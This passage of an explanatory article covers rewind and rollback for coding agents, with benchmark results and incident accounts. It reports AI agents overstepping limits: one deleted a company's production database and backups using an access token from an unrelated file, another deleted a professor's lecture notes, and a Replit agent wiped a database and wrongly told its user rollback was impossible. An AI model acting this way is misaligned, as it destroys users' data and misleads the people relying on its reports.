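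In a test on 82 long engineering tasks using GPT-5.4, an agent with the full rewind system completed 87.8% of them, compared with 62.2% for an agent that could only continue from its current state. The improvement depended on both restoring the files and keeping notes about why the agent went back. Without the notes, the success rate was 51.2%. When the system kept the notes and restored the context but left the files as they were, the rate was 43.9%. Both rates were lower than that of the agent that never went back.

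A file's contents can matter even when a substitute behaves the same way. In one task, the agent had to repair a library that astronomers use to read image files, while leaving six deliberately broken test files unchanged. In one run, the agent chose the wrong setting for a cataloguing tool, which "fixed" the six files by overwriting them. The agent then made six new broken files, which the library correctly rejected, but their contents differed from the originals', so the run failed. An agent that restarted from scratch recovered the original files every time but lost its good repairs, and it never completed the task in 26 restarts. The agent that could rewind made the same mistake with the setting, went back to just before it, and finished the task.

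Notes from an abandoned attempt can mislead, though. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should keep lessons about how the environment works and discard claims about the state it has just undone. In the astronomy case, "this setting overwrites unreadable files" is still true after the rewind, but "the catalogue is finished" is not. Their system records what earlier attempts achieved but stores it as history, so an agent can reuse a route it found before without assuming it still has whatever it picked up on the way.

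Deleting something from an agent's memory is difficult because a summary based on the deleted record may survive and keep influencing what the agent does, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents*. They surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that researchers had focused more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from mistakes in it.

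AgentRewind restores only the working folder. Zhuang and colleagues note that it cannot undo network requests or anything that happened on another company's servers. A network request caused the best-known accident of this kind in 2026.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a password didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, where PocketOS kept its data. It found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command, which erased the live database and the backups.

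The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The newest backup he could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while their customers stood at the counter. Some newer clients had no account in the restored database, though the payment system was still billing them.

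Railway then recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Those 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch, more than 30 hours after the deletion. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that PocketOS was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) was slightly more cautious, describing the data as restored "apparently in full".

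Crane and Railway agree that the data came back, and Crane would have had good reason to complain if it hadn't. On this point, their later accounts are more credible than OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), which lists "significant data loss". That incident summary is AI-generated and fits Crane's first post much better than what he said afterwards.

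The source of the recovered data is less clear. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which of these his colleagues used. He also doesn't give the date of the recovered copy, so nobody outside the two companies can check whether "all" includes the bookings from that Friday afternoon.

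Recovering the data did not undo the weekend's disruption. Rental companies had turned up to work without their records, and any bookings they entered after Crane restored the old backup were in a different version of the database from the one Railway recovered. Somebody presumably had to merge the two, because overwriting the database with the recovered copy would have repeated the full-snapshot mistake and erased any new bookings.

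PocketOS may also have been lucky. Another customer had lost a volume through the same command earlier that month, and a Railway employee replied in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway has since changed the command to schedule the deletion, and customers have 48 hours to cancel it. This is a better kind of undo than a backup, because a customer who cancels keeps the original volume.

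It doesn't protect against everything. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer, docrocket-mad, had run a command that erased the tables *inside* a database, including an entire business's bookings and financial records, and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The hosting company replied that the two cases were completely different because the customer's volume was intact and working as expected, so by its criterion nothing was missing.

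### William Baude's lecture notes

In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages and went to lunch. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of his constitutional law notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. He later recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies of files online. The Russian radio station Говорит Москва reported in *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго* that he got all of them back.

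A service like Dropbox keeps a folder the same on several devices, so when a file disappears from one, the service normally removes it from the others too. That makes it not quite a backup, but Dropbox also keeps deleted files for a while, usually at least 30 days, so people can recover them. If Baude had noticed the loss a year later, he might have had no copy anywhere. But Dropbox copies changes almost immediately, so he probably lost less recent work than he would have with a nightly backup. Neither report mentions anything that stayed missing.

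Baude was right not to take the deletion as final, and an agent's claims about what can be undone are generally worth checking. In 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, Fortune (2025) reported.
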